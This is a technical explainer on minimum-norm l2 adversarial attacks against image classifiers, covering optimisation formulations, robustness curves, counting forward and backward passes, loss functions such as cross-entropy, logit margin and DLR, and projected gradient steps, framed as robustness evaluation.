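# Minimum-norm adversarial attacks in the l2 norm and what they cost to compute

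## Adversarial examples and how the work of an attack is counted

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model mislabels it. The best-known cases are images. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of a curly-coated retriever next to an altered copy that Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, labels as a microwave. The pixel changes have a total length of 0.7, on a scale where turning one greyscale pixel from black to white has length 1. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first reported the effect in image classifiers in 2013.

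An attack is a procedure that produces such inputs. A criminal might use one to get malware past a filter, but researchers mostly run attacks on their own models, to find out how small a change makes them fail. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest such change, measured here by Euclidean length, also called the l2 norm.

### The classifier and its gradients

To a classifier, an image is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, each between 0 and 1. A grey image has one number per pixel and a colour image has three, so a picture from CIFAR-10 (a standard test set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes) has $d = 3{,}072$. The network turns $x$ into one raw score per class, $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$. These scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

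$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit. So the softmax doesn't affect the label, and an attacker can work with the logits directly. The useful quantity is the logit margin, the score of the true class $y$ minus the highest score among the others:

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x)$$

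If the true class "dog" scores 4.1 and the runner-up "cat" scores 2.6, the margin is 1.5, and the attacker has to push it below zero.

Training computes the gradient of a loss with respect to the network's weights and uses it to adjust them. An attack keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input. This gradient has $d$ entries, one per pixel value, and each is the rate at which the loss changes as that value changes. A short move along the gradient raises the loss more than any other move of the same length.

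Computing the gradient requires full knowledge of the network, which is called the white-box setting. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, adopt this setting because they consider it conservative but realistic. An attacker without access to the network can train a substitute model, attack that, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the original. The assumption also holds for someone testing a defence, since the tester has the weights.

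The length of a perturbation $\delta$ is $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. Common test values are 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3.0 for ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a length of 0.5 changes each value by about 0.009, a little over two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. A length of 3.0 spread evenly over a 224-by-224 ImageNet image changes each value by about two steps. Euclidean length doesn't capture what people notice, as Rony and colleagues acknowledge, but it is easy to compute and differentiate.

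### Two optimisation problems

A fixed-radius attack starts from a maximum length $\varepsilon$, the radius, and looks for the worst loss within it:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

Here $L$ is any loss that grows as the classifier does worse on the true label $y$. A minimum-norm attack has no radius to start from:

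$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(x+\delta) < 0, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

Both problems have the same last condition, which keeps the result a valid image. If the classifier already gets $x$ wrong, the solution to the second problem is $\delta = 0$.

Rony and colleagues explain why the second problem is harder. In the fixed-radius problem, both conditions concern $\delta$ alone, so if a step takes the image outside the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ or outside the range 0 to 1, simple arithmetic brings it back. In the second problem, the condition $m(x+\delta) < 0$ concerns the network's output. The set of images that satisfy it can have almost any shape, and no formula gives the point in that set nearest to $x$, which is the point the attack must find.

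The minimum-norm and fixed-radius problems are closely related in principle. The size of the smallest perturbation for an image determines, for every radius, whether a misclassified input exists within it. Conversely, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) points out that a solver for fixed radii can find the minimum by binary search. The solutions differ, though. A minimum-norm attack stops just across the decision boundary (the surface where the predicted label changes), with a margin barely below zero, while a fixed-radius attack uses the whole radius to make the margin as negative as it can.

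Both problems as written are untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack requires one particular wrong label $t$, so $f_t$ has to exceed every other logit. The shortest untargeted perturbation is the shortest one over all possible targets, so Carlini and Wagner treat an untargeted attack as a faster and often less accurate substitute for attacking each target in turn and keeping the closest result. Attacking every target would take nine runs per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet.

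Perturbations are much longer when the attack must reach a particular wrong class. Rony and colleagues ran their attack for 1,000 steps against an undefended CIFAR-10 network and found a mean perturbation length of 0.148 with no target. The mean was 0.287 averaged over the nine possible targets, and 0.405 for the hardest target of each image. A target can also be used only to guide the search. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, steer some runs towards a likely wrong class but accept any misclassification found on the way. Distances below are untargeted unless stated otherwise.

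### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Let $d^*$ be the true smallest distance from an image to an adversarial example. If an attack returns a misclassified image at distance 0.6, then $d^* \le 0.6$, which anyone can check by running the classifier once on that image. A closer adversarial example may still exist. If the attack returns no adversarial example, the result proves nothing about the image, because either a poor search or a robust classifier could explain the failure.

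Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, call an attack exact if it always finds the true minimum and heuristic otherwise. Every gradient-based attack is heuristic. They also prove that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given radius is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units (which output the larger of zero and their input), so nobody expects an exact method that is fast on every network. This is a worst-case result based on networks constructed to compute Boolean formulas, and trained image classifiers could be easier.

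On small networks, exact solvers can be used to measure how loose the bound is. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) trained a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and compared the Carlini–Wagner attack with a solver that proves its answer minimal. They used the l∞ norm (the largest change to any one pixel) and the l1 norm (the sum of all the changes). Under l∞, the attack's distortion was about 12% above the true minimum on average, and in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% lower than the attack's result. The attack had followed the gradient into a local minimum. It reached the true minimum when they started it a small step in that direction, but random starting steps did not help much, and an attacker does not know the right direction.

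For the l2 norm, Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, found a larger gap. Over the MNIST digits they show, the exact distances averaged 31.6% less than those from the Carlini–Wagner attack. Marro and Lombardi found a much smaller gap when they took the best of seven attacks for each image. On small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the pool overestimated the exact distance by 2.04% to 4.65% on average. The networks and settings differ, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of pooling, but it fits the idea that different attacks get stuck at different suboptimal points. The bigger caveat is that exact solvers could handle only a few hundred neurons in 2017, and a gap measured on networks that small may not carry over to the ones people want to defend.

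A certificate gives a lower bound on $d^*$ by proving that no adversarial example exists within some distance. On a small network that Jordan and colleagues trained to tell 1s from 7s, a fast certification method guaranteed an average l2 distance of 1.289, and the exact average was 1.555. For larger networks, a popular technique is randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to the input and derives a radius within which the label provably stays the same. According to *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025), there is still a notable gap between the robustness that such methods certify and the robustness that attacks measure. For any given image, $d^*$ lies between the certified radius and the distance at which an attack succeeds.

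### From distances to the robustness curve

Robust accuracy at radius $\varepsilon$ is the share of images that the classifier still gets right when an attacker may use perturbations up to that length. If $d(x)$ is the distance an attack found for image $x$, and $N$ is the number of images, then

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{\text{number of images with } d(x) > \varepsilon}{N}$$

Plotting $\rho$ against $\varepsilon$ gives the robustness curve. Suppose a minimum-norm attack on five images returns the distances 0, 0.2, 0.45, 0.7 and 1.3. The classifier gets the image at distance 0 wrong without any perturbation.

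| Radius | Images still correct | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 up to 0.2 | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| 0.2 up to 0.45 | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| 0.45 up to 0.7 | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 0.7 up to 1.3 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 1.3 and above | 0 of 5 | 0% |

The five distances from one run give the entire curve. The area under it equals their mean, 0.53. The optimality score, a common way of ranking attacks, starts from this area. An equally strong fixed-radius attack at 0.5 would break the first three images and leave 40% unbroken, which is one point on the curve. It would not show whether the remaining two images break at 0.51 or at 5.

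An attack's distances are upper bounds on the true minimum distances, so its robust accuracy curve always lies on or above the true one, and the gap can vary with the radius. Say a better attack reduces the fourth distance from 0.7 to 0.4. Robust accuracy at radius 0.5 then drops from 40% to 20%, though the classifier hasn't changed. Reducing the fifth distance from 1.3 to 1.1 would not change robust accuracy at that radius.

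Evaluations use this freedom to report accuracy at several radii. For each MNIST image, Rony and colleagues took the shortest perturbation found by any of three attacks. These distances gave accuracies of 40.8% for an undefended network and 87.2% for their own defended network at radius 1.5, and 9.2% and 74.8% at radius 2.0. With fixed-radius attacks, each additional radius requires another run, as *Adversarial Pruning* (2024) notes. AutoAttack, the standard bundle of four attacks, reports accuracy at a single radius. To get a curve of accuracy against radius, Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten radii per model and join the points with straight lines.

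The extra points on the curve can change which defence looks stronger. Scionis and colleagues found pairs of defended models whose curves cross, with one model ahead at the usual radius and the other ahead at a larger one. When they varied the l2 radius on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. A fixed-radius attack is still sensible for someone who cares about only one radius, since it can use all its computation there.

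### Counting passes

Each step of a plain gradient attack runs the network forwards once, to get the logits and the loss, and backwards once, to get the gradient at the input. The two passes take about the same amount of computation. *Accelerating Adversarial Perturbation by 50% with Semi-backward Propagation* (Bu, 2022) explains why for a single linear layer: the forward pass multiplies the layer's input by the weight matrix, and the backward pass multiplies a gradient by the transpose of that matrix, which takes the same amount of arithmetic. A training step also computes the gradient for the weights, which takes that amount again. An attack doesn't need the weight gradient, but software often computes it by default. Switching it off made a 50-step attack on a ResNet-50 run 1.36 to 1.48 times faster across six attack libraries, close to the factor of 1.5 expected from the arithmetic.

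The natural unit of work is the pass, forward or backward. A thousand plain gradient steps take 2,000 passes. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) count the same way in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, estimating that the usual 20 to 100 steps take roughly 40 to 200 times as much computation as one ordinary prediction.

Counting steps instead can mislead badly, because implementations differ in how much computation they do per step. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of attacks and found that some compute the gradients of two logits separately, which takes three passes per step instead of the two needed to differentiate their difference. One library's version of DeepFool, an early minimum-norm attack, averaged 269 forward and 1,341 backward passes per CIFAR-10 image. Some attacks also run restarts or tune a parameter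 inside each run.

Counting only forward passes leaves out the other computation in an attack. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) count this way in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, but they also report running times. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, four of the five l2 attacks they tested took 24 to 27 milliseconds per forward pass. The fifth, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, took 84 because each of its steps needs a gradient for every class and a time-consuming projection.

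To make things worse, papers use the word "query" for different things, including papers that share several authors:

| Work | What it counts | Its figure for 1,000 plain steps | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rony and colleagues | gradients | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Pintor and colleagues | forward passes ("queries") | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Cinà and colleagues | forward plus backward passes ("queries") | 2,000 | 2,000 |
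| Scionis and colleagues | forward plus backward passes ("queries") | 2,000 | 2,000 |

A budget of 1,000 queries therefore allows 1,000 steps in Pintor and colleagues' experiments but only 500 in those of Scionis and colleagues. From here on, an attack's work means the number of forward plus backward passes for one image, and any figure in another unit is labeled with that unit. This count is for comparing attacks on the same model and doesn't predict running time across models. In Bu's timings, the same 50-step attack on 16 images took 2.1 seconds on a ResNet-18 and 16.5 seconds on a ResNet-152.

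## Loss functions: cross-entropy and logit margins

An attack can't use gradient descent on the label directly, because the label is constant on each side of the decision boundary and its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. Attacks instead follow the gradient of a loss, a smoother function of the logits. The loss's value should show whether the classifier is wrong, and its gradient should remain usable from the original image to the boundary. If the attack minimises the sum of the loss and the perturbation length, the loss gradient should also stay roughly the same size along the way.

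### How the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

Cross-entropy is the usual loss for training classifiers, and most early attacks reused it. For the true class $y$ it is

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y) = -\log p_y(x) = -f_y(x) + \log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$$

An untargeted attack tries to increase this value. Its gradient with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,(\nabla_x f_i - \nabla_x f_y)$$

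In the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input, each wrong class $i$ contributes the gradient of $z_i - z_y$, its logit minus the true class's logit, weighted by its probability $p_i$. These weights add up to $1 - p_y$, so the gradient is small when the classifier is confident in the true class $y$.

Suppose three classes have logits (10, 0, −2) and the first is the true class. Their probabilities are about 0.99995, 0.000045 and 0.000006. The cross-entropy gradient weights $\nabla f_2 - \nabla f_1$ and $\nabla f_3 - \nabla f_1$ by the last two probabilities, which add up to about 0.00005. The margin loss $-m(x)$ is $f_2 - f_1$ here, so its gradient is $\nabla f_2 - \nabla f_1$ with a weight of exactly 1.

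A fixed-radius attack normally rescales the gradient before each step, so a small gradient is harmless unless the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives (1000, 0, −200). The classifier assigns every image the same label as before, but the second probability is now $e^{-1000}$, or about $10^{-434}$. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so every weight in the cross-entropy gradient becomes zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The margin gradient keeps its direction and becomes 100 times longer.

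The gradient loses its $\nabla f_y$ term much earlier. Software usually computes the weight on this term as $p_y - 1$, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds $p_y$ to exactly 1 once the true class's logit leads by about 17. The remaining terms still raise the other logits, but no term lowers the true one.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed the effect on a CIFAR-10 network defended by Atzmon and colleagues' method. Cross-entropy attacks with an l∞ radius of 0.031 lowered its accuracy only slightly, from 81.30% on clean images to 78.94%. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss made the same attack far more effective, and the margin loss lowered robust accuracy to about 40%.

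Targeted attacks minimise the cross-entropy $-\log p_t$ for the target class $t$. The weights in its gradient add up to $1 - p_t$, so the gradient keeps its full strength until the target wins. With the second class as target, for example, the logits (10, 0, −2) give a total weight of 0.99995. Software can still lose the gradient by computing the softmax first, rounding $p_t$ to zero and then taking the logarithm. That is probably why Carlini and Wagner found zero gradients on networks trained with defensive distillation, which inflates the logits. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 482 with the defence and 5.8 without it.

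### High loss without a wrong label

Cross-entropy has a second weakness: it depends only on the probability of the true class, while the predicted label is the class with the highest probability. With ten classes, the classifier is certainly right if $p_y$ is above 0.5 (a loss below 0.69) and certainly wrong if $p_y$ is below 0.1 (a loss above 2.30). Between these values, the loss does not determine whether the classifier is right, even in exact arithmetic.

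*Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025) reports two perturbed versions of one CIFAR-10 image. The first had a true-class probability of 30.25% and a loss of 1.196, and the classifier still labelled it correctly. The second had a higher true-class probability, 34.74%, and a lower loss, 1.057, but the classifier mislabelled it. An attack that keeps only the version with the highest loss would discard the successful one.

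Cross-entropy can be much higher on an image the model classifies correctly than on one it misclassifies. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares a nearly uniform prediction that is still correct with a near tie between two classes that is wrong. With ten classes, for example, the first prediction might give 0.11 to the true class, 0.09 to one other and 0.10 to each of the rest, while the second gives 0.49 to the true class and 0.51 to a wrong one. The losses are 2.21 and 0.71, so maximising cross-entropy favours the first image, even though it doesn't fool the model. This can't happen with only two classes, because the model misclassifies an image exactly when the true class's probability falls below a half.

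The margin loss has no such problem. As *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) sets out, it is negative for every correct prediction and zero or positive for every error, counting ties as errors. It is also closely related to cross-entropy. The softmax denominators cancel, so

$$\max_{j\neq y} f_j - f_y = \log \max_{j \neq y} p_j - \log p_y$$

In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) treat the logit margin as the sum of two cross-entropy terms, an untargeted one and a targeted one aimed at the runner-up class. When the model's prediction is confident, the untargeted term has almost no gradient, but the targeted term's gradient is close to its maximum.

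Concentrating on the runner-up helps even without gradients. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) reports tests of Square Attack, which makes random changes and uses only the network's outputs, against a ResNet-50. With a limit of 15,000 iterations, the attack succeeded on 85.0% of images with untargeted cross-entropy and 98.7% with the margin. Fixing one wrong class as the target early in the run raised the cross-entropy success rate to 98.0%. Square Attack computes no gradients, so vanishing gradients can't explain the gap. The likelier reason is that the margin follows the leading wrong class at every step, while cross-entropy also improves when progress is spread over many classes.

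The class with the second-highest logit isn't always the nearest. Suppose the second class trails the top class by 10 and moving one unit towards it closes the gap by 5, while the third trails by 12 and moving one unit towards it closes the gap by 12. The second class is two units away and the third only one, but the margin gradient points towards the second. Running the attack against several target classes guards against this but takes more passes.

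### Carlini and Wagner's seven objectives

Carlini and Wagner tested the choice of loss directly, in a targeted minimum-norm attack. They replaced the condition "the classifier outputs $t$" with a function that should be zero or negative exactly when the condition holds, and then minimised

$$\|\delta\|_2 + c \cdot g(x+\delta)$$

where $c$ is the penalty weight. They tried seven choices of $g$, which the paper calls $f_1$ to $f_7$ and which appear below as $g_1$ to $g_7$ because $f$ already stands for the logits. In the formulas, $(u)^+$ means $\max(u, 0)$ and $\mathrm{softplus}(u)$ means $\log(1+e^u)$.

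The test used 1,000 random MNIST instances, with 20 rounds of binary search over $c$ for each instance and 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser per round. That is 200,000 steps, or 400,000 passes, per image and target. The figures below are for runs that kept pixels between 0 and 1 by a change of variables, writing each pixel value as $(\tanh w + 1)/2$ and optimising $w$. "Random target" means a wrong class drawn at random, and "easiest target" means the best result over all wrong classes.

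| Objective | Formula as printed | Random target: mean distance | Random target: success | Easiest target: mean distance | Easiest target: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g_1$ | $1 + \log p_t$ | 4.35 | 100% | 2.46 | 100% |
| $g_2$ | $(\max_{i\neq t} p_i - p_t)^+$ | 3.22 | 44% | 4.55 | 80% |
| $g_3$ | $\mathrm{softplus}(\max_{i\neq t} p_i - p_t) - \log 2$ | 3.47 | 44% | 4.54 | 77% |
| $g_4$ | $(0.5 - p_t)^+$ | 4.03 | 55% | 5.01 | 86% |
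| $g_5$ | $-\log(2p_t - 2)$ | 3.58 | 100% | 1.97 | 100% |
| $g_6$ | $(\max_{i\neq t} f_i - f_t)^+$ | 3.47 | 100% | 1.94 | 100% |
| $g_7$ | $\mathrm{softplus}(\max_{i\neq t} f_i - f_t) - \log 2$ | 3.53 | 100% | 1.96 | 100% |

The means cover successful attacks only, so the 3.22 for $g_2$, though lower than the 3.47 for $g_6$, leaves out more than half of the instances, presumably the harder ones. The cleanest comparison is between these two losses, because they have the same formula except that $g_2$ uses probabilities and $g_6$ uses logits. Switching to logits raised the success rate from 44% to 100%. The same jump occurs between $g_3$ and $g_7$.

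Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy, their $f_1$, the worst performer and report a factor of three between the best and worst objectives, but their table supports a narrower claim. Of the four objectives that always succeeded, $g_1$ gave the longest perturbations, about 25% longer than $g_6$ for random targets. The ratios are larger only in comparisons with objectives that often failed. The order was the same on CIFAR-10, though the paper prints only the MNIST figures.

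### Two formulas that don't work as printed

The $g_1$ result is weaker evidence against cross-entropy than it looks, because two of the printed formulas break the paper's own condition that the objective is at most zero exactly when the attack succeeds. For the logits (10, 0, −2) with the second class as target, $\log p_t$ is about −10 and $g_1$ is about −9, which should mean success, although the true class is far ahead. If the target's probability rises to 0.9, $g_1$ becomes positive, which should mean failure. Minimising this formula would therefore lower the target's probability. The $g_5$ formula takes the logarithm of $2p_t - 2$, which is never positive, so the objective is undefined for every input.

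Carlini (2024) later turned the list into a test question that asks language models which equations violate the specification. The scoring program rejects the answer "only $f_5$".

The obvious corrections to $g_1$ and $g_5$ don't explain why their measured distances differ (4.35 and 3.58). Reversing the sign of $g_1$ gives $-\log p_t - 1$, and deleting the "−2" from $g_5$ gives $-\log(2p_t) = -\log p_t - \log 2$. These differ only by a constant, which Carlini and Wagner say doesn't affect the result. If these are the intended formulas, the code for at least one objective computed something else. If $g_5$ was ordinary targeted cross-entropy, its distance was within about 3% of the distance for the margin loss.

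Even the repaired versions don't match the condition exactly. They reach zero when the target's probability is 0.37 or 0.5, but with ten classes the target can be the most likely class at a lower probability. $g_4$, as printed, has the same defect because it is zero only when $p_t$ is at least 0.5. Only $g_2$, $g_3$, $g_6$ and $g_7$ change sign, or reach zero, where the target ties with the highest-scoring other class.

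### Why one penalty weight can't suit a probability

Carlini and Wagner's explanation for the poor objectives starts with the first step away from the original image. A step of length $s$ adds $s$ to the perturbation length and lowers the other term by at most $c\,\|\nabla g\|\,s$. The attack makes progress only if

$$c > \frac{1}{\|\nabla g\|}$$

"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" reports an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$, or one millionth, around the original image, and about $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. So $c$ has to be around a million to get the attack moving. Near the boundary, the same $c$ makes the misclassification term outweigh the length term by a factor of about 500,000. The attack then moves in the direction where $g$ falls fastest, and the length has almost no effect. When $c$ was allowed to range from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$, its average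 value for $g_4$ was $10^6$.

The shape of the softmax causes this. Along a straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the target class's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9 over the first 1,000 test images. Its probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, flat at first and steep near the boundary. A difference of logits has a much steadier slope, so one value of $c$ can balance the two terms over the whole path.

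Penalising the squared length, as their final attack does, lets descent always begin, because the squared length has zero slope at the original image. But descent then stalls when the perturbation's length reaches about $c\,\|\nabla g\|/2$, which is tiny unless $c$ is huge.

The explanation fits $g_4$, which is built directly from $p_t$, but it doesn't fit targeted cross-entropy, $f_1$, to which the paper attaches the $2^{-20}$ figure. As the example above showed, the gradient of $-\log p_t$ has a weight close to 1 around a confidently classified image. The paper's derivation treats the gradient of $f_1$ as if it were the gradient of the probability, which would give a figure of $2^{-20}$.

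Later results support the view that the trouble comes from the combined objective rather than from using probabilities. Xie and colleagues used the difference $\max_{j\neq y} p_j - p_y$, essentially $g_2$ without the cut-off at zero, in fixed-radius l∞ attacks on 29 defended networks. On every network, it gave lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, the logit margin and a third loss described below, by 0.03 to 1.56 percentage points. These attacks use only the sign of each gradient entry and have no penalty weight, so the size of the gradient doesn't matter unless it rounds to zero. On the logits (10, 0, −2), the weights in this gradient are about 0.0001, and multiplying the logits by 100 rounds them to zero, as it does for cross-entropy.

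### The confidence parameter

Carlini and Wagner built their final l2 attack on $g_6$, with one addition:

$$g(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} f_i(x') - f_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The confidence parameter $\kappa$ sets how far the target's logit must exceed the largest other logit before the loss stops decreasing. For an untargeted attack, the corresponding loss is $\max(m(x'), -\kappa)$.

Suppose the second class is the target and the attack has moved the logits from (10, 0, −2) to (3, 4, −1), so the target now leads by 1. With $\kappa = 0$, the loss and its gradient are both zero, so only the length term acts, pulling the image back towards the original until it reaches the boundary again. With $\kappa = 5$, the loss is −1 and its gradient keeps increasing the target's lead until it reaches 5, which produces a longer perturbation and a more confident error.

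A search for the shortest perturbation therefore uses $\kappa = 0$, as Carlini and Wagner did in their main experiments. They used larger values to make adversarial examples that also fool a different network. Because $\kappa$ is in logit units, its effect depends on the scale of a network's logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100, for example, turns a lead of 0.05 into a lead of 5.

### The difference-of-logits ratio

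The margin gradient also grows and shrinks with the logits. Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle hide the gradient of the margin loss too. Their alternative is the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{f_y - \max_{j \neq y} f_j}{f_{\pi_1} - f_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $f_{\pi_1}$ and $f_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits (10, 0, −2), the loss is $-10/12$, about −0.83. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives $-1000/1200$, which is the same value, and leaves the gradient with respect to the image unchanged. Adding a constant to every logit also has no effect. The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correct prediction and is positive for a wrong one.

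Croce and Hein compared the three losses on 43 networks trained for l∞ robustness, using 100 steps, five restarts and their own step-size rule. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. On individual networks, the margin loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. The two differ by less than one point on average, so the main benefit of DLR is that it falls behind by less in the worst case.

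Because of its denominator, the loss needs at least three classes, and *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* has to set it to zero by convention when the top three logits are equal. The denominator also lets the loss improve without the predicted label coming any closer to changing. If the third logit in the example falls from −2 to −10, the loss rises from −0.83 to −0.5, although the true class still leads by 10.

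Targeting one class at a time strengthens the attack. Croce and Hein's targeted loss uses $f_y - f_t$ in the numerator and replaces $f_{\pi_3}$ with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits, so it needs at least four classes. On all but one of 36 CIFAR and ImageNet networks, nine targeted runs gave lower robust accuracy than five untargeted restarts, by up to 12.48 points. On the six networks trained for l2 robustness, the difference was 0.44 to 2.6 points. Part of the improvement may come from extra computation, since nine runs take 1.8 times as many passes as five.

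Changing the logit loss cannot fix gradients that are uninformative for other reasons. Against a defence that makes the classifier discontinuous, an attack using the targeted DLR loss left robust accuracy at 32.34%, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%.

### Rescaled cross-entropy, and what the choice is worth in l2

Another remedy keeps cross-entropy and rescales the logits before every step. An earlier loss, MIFPE, divides them by the gap between the largest and second-largest logit, treating that gap as a constant when it computes the gradient. The logits (10, 0, −2) become (1, 0, −0.2), which lowers the true class's probability from 0.99995 to about 0.60. Multiplying the original logits by 100 does not change the rescaled ones, because the gap grows by the same factor. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*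 (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds a further scaling factor, recomputed at each step to make the relevant part of the gradient as large as possible relative to the rounding error.

The tests used five CIFAR-10 networks at an l2 radius of 0.5, with 100 steps per loss. The figures are robust accuracies in percent, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The last column is for AutoAttack, which uses at least 4,900 steps.

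| Defence | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | Rescaled cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovering limits, first network | 81.71 | 80.93 | 80.94 | 80.57 | 80.53 |
| Uncovering limits, second network | 75.20 | 74.89 | 74.95 | 74.56 | 74.50 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 74.77 | 73.88 | 73.89 | 73.66 | 73.66 |
| Decoupling direction and norm | 66.56 | 67.00 | 67.02 | 66.49 | 66.44 |
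| MMA training | 66.22 | 66.58 | 66.60 | 66.16 | 66.09 |

Rescaled cross-entropy came within 0.07 points of AutoAttack on every network. Nearly all the gain came from the simple rescaling, since the additional factor improved on MIFPE by at most 0.01 points here.

Yu and colleagues attribute the weakness of plain cross-entropy to rounding error. This explanation is convincing for networks with huge logits but less so for these. By their bound, a lead of 10 logits gives a relative error of roughly 0.2% in 32-bit arithmetic if the gradient of the logit difference has length 1. Rescaling also changes how much weight each wrong class gets, which could account for some of the improvement. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the reduction in rounding error.

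Croce and Hein likewise found little difference between losses in l2. On their six networks trained for l2 robustness, the three losses were within 0.8 points of one another with the same step-size rule. Plain cross-entropy was strongest on four of the five CIFAR-10 networks, and the margin loss was strongest on the fifth and on ImageNet.

For fixed-radius l2 attacks on networks like these, the choice of loss changes the result by about a point. It can matter far more on a network with inflated logits, or in an attack that adds the loss to the perturbation length. Switching losses doesn't add passes, but trying all four on the same image raises a 100-step attack from 200 passes to 800.

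## Gradient steps, projections and step-size schedules

The gradient of the loss gives a direction at each point, but an attack also needs a step size, a way to keep the perturbation within the radius and a way to keep the image valid. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual method at a fixed radius, and most stronger attacks modify it. The version described here uses gradient ascent, despite its name, because it maximises the loss.

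### One iteration of l2 projected gradient descent

Let $\delta$ be the current perturbation, $\alpha$ the step size and $\varepsilon$ the radius. One iteration computes

$$\hat g = \frac{\nabla_x L(x+\delta,\,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x+\delta,\,y)\|_2}, \qquad u = \delta + \alpha\,\hat g, \qquad v = u \cdot \min\!\Big(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\|u\|_2}\Big)$$

and then clips every value of $x+v$ to the range 0 to 1. The formula for $v$ is the projection onto the ball. It leaves $u$ alone if it is short enough and otherwise shrinks it to length $\varepsilon$ without changing its direction. The same formula serves outside images: *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) uses it to limit perturbations of audio.

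Suppose an image has only two pixels, $x = (0.62, 0.50)$, and the attack uses a radius of 0.5 and a step size of 0.2. Earlier steps have produced $\delta = (0.36, 0.20)$, and the gradient at that point is $(0.003, 0.004)$.

| Operation | Result | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the gradient | (0.003, 0.004) | 0.005 |
| Divide by its length | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 |
| Multiply by the step size | (0.12, 0.16) | 0.2 |
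| Add to the perturbation | (0.48, 0.36) | 0.6 |
| Project onto the ball | (0.40, 0.30) | 0.5 |
| Clip the image (1.02, 0.80) to (1.00, 0.80) | (0.38, 0.30) | 0.484 |

Clipping can't push the perturbation back outside the ball, because the original pixels are valid and clipping only moves a value towards its original. But it leaves the perturbation slightly shorter than the radius allows. The closest point to (0.48, 0.36) that satisfies both limits is (0.38, 0.325), which has length 0.5. Projecting and then clipping is therefore an approximation, but it takes little compute, and the next step can use up the remaining length.

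### Why attacks divide the gradient by its length

Without dividing the gradient by its $\ell_2$ norm, the step in the example would be $0.2 \times 0.005 = 0.001$ long. Under the margin loss, multiplying all the logits by 100 would lengthen it to 0.1. With the division, the step is 0.2 long in both cases. The step size is then a distance in pixel space, so an attacker can set it as a fraction of the radius.

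The gradient's length also changes within a single run. Rony and colleagues normalise the gradient because cross-entropy often starts very low and grows by several orders of magnitude during the search. In the earlier three-class example, the cross-entropy weights add up to about 0.00005, compared with about a half near a tie between two classes. A fixed multiplier that produced a step of length 0.01 at the start would produce one of length 100 near the boundary.

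Dividing the gradient by its Euclidean length keeps its direction, which is the best one for an l2 attack. An l∞ attack instead moves every pixel by the same amount, following the sign of its gradient entry.

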